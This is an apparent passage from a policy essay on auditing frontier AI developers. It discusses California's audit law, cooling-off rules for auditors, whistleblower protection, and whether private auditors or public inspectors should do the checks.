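The author notes to *Trust but Verify*, the study of California's frontier AI law, show how closely experts in this field are connected to developers, government and funders. Of its 13 authors, one has since joined Anthropic, another works at the state office that receives developers' incident reports, and two have moved to a philanthropic funder. One of its advisers, who also co-wrote the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, is now at OpenAI. These connections don't suggest that their work was biased, but it would be hard to staff an audit with experts who had none.

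Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods both for people who move from a company to its auditor and for people who move the other way, but California adopted only the first. An auditing firm can't assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the company during the previous 12 months. An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The final version only bars them from seeking, negotiating or accepting one while they are working on the audit.

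A longer ban would remove much of the temptation but make auditing less attractive to people who could easily work for a developer instead. Paying auditors during the cooling-off period would reduce that problem but make audits more expensive.

Auditors also depend on employees who will speak frankly. Illinois protects safety staff who report violations or serious dangers to the authorities, but that protection may not cover someone who tells a private auditor the same thing. Legislators could extend it to honest answers during an audit. Companies would probably object that this made it harder to discipline staff who revealed more than the auditor needed, so the law would have to specify which disclosures it covered.

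### Private auditors or public inspectors

Most participants in this debate have something to gain from their preferred system. Developers want to protect their secrets and control their release dates. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI companies, and deeper access would give those organisations more work and influence. The Transparency Coalition, a campaign group whose staff testified for California's audit laws, wants AI auditors to work like accounting firms.

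The Transparency Coalition argues in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that accountants put their reputations at stake when they approve a company's books. Its example is Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of Enron, an energy company that had committed fraud. But the example also suggests that the risk to an auditor's reputation isn't enough, because Andersen approved the accounts anyway. An auditor's collapse is also a poor remedy if the failed audit has already helped someone build a biological weapon.

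Brundage and colleagues accept that private auditors need supervision and propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American public companies. The new body would be a nonprofit with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. California's verification scheme has some of these features, since the state can suspend an organisation for misleading reports or conflicts of interest. A discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would have the federal government license and oversee such organisations. Virginia is studying whether to do something similar.

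Public inspection would go further, because officials would carry out the checks themselves. They wouldn't depend on the company for fees, and a law could give them the right to enter and see records without negotiating a contract. Brundage and colleagues think government involvement will probably be necessary at AAL-4, partly because inspectors would need access to national security information. They worry about relying entirely on governments at lower levels, because governments may lack the expertise and flexibility to keep up.

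Public inspections can also lack rigor. The New York City officials who enforced the city's hiring law had no client to please, but they missed most of the potential problems that state auditors found. A government that employed its own AI inspectors would therefore need someone to repeat a sample of their work, as it would with private auditors.
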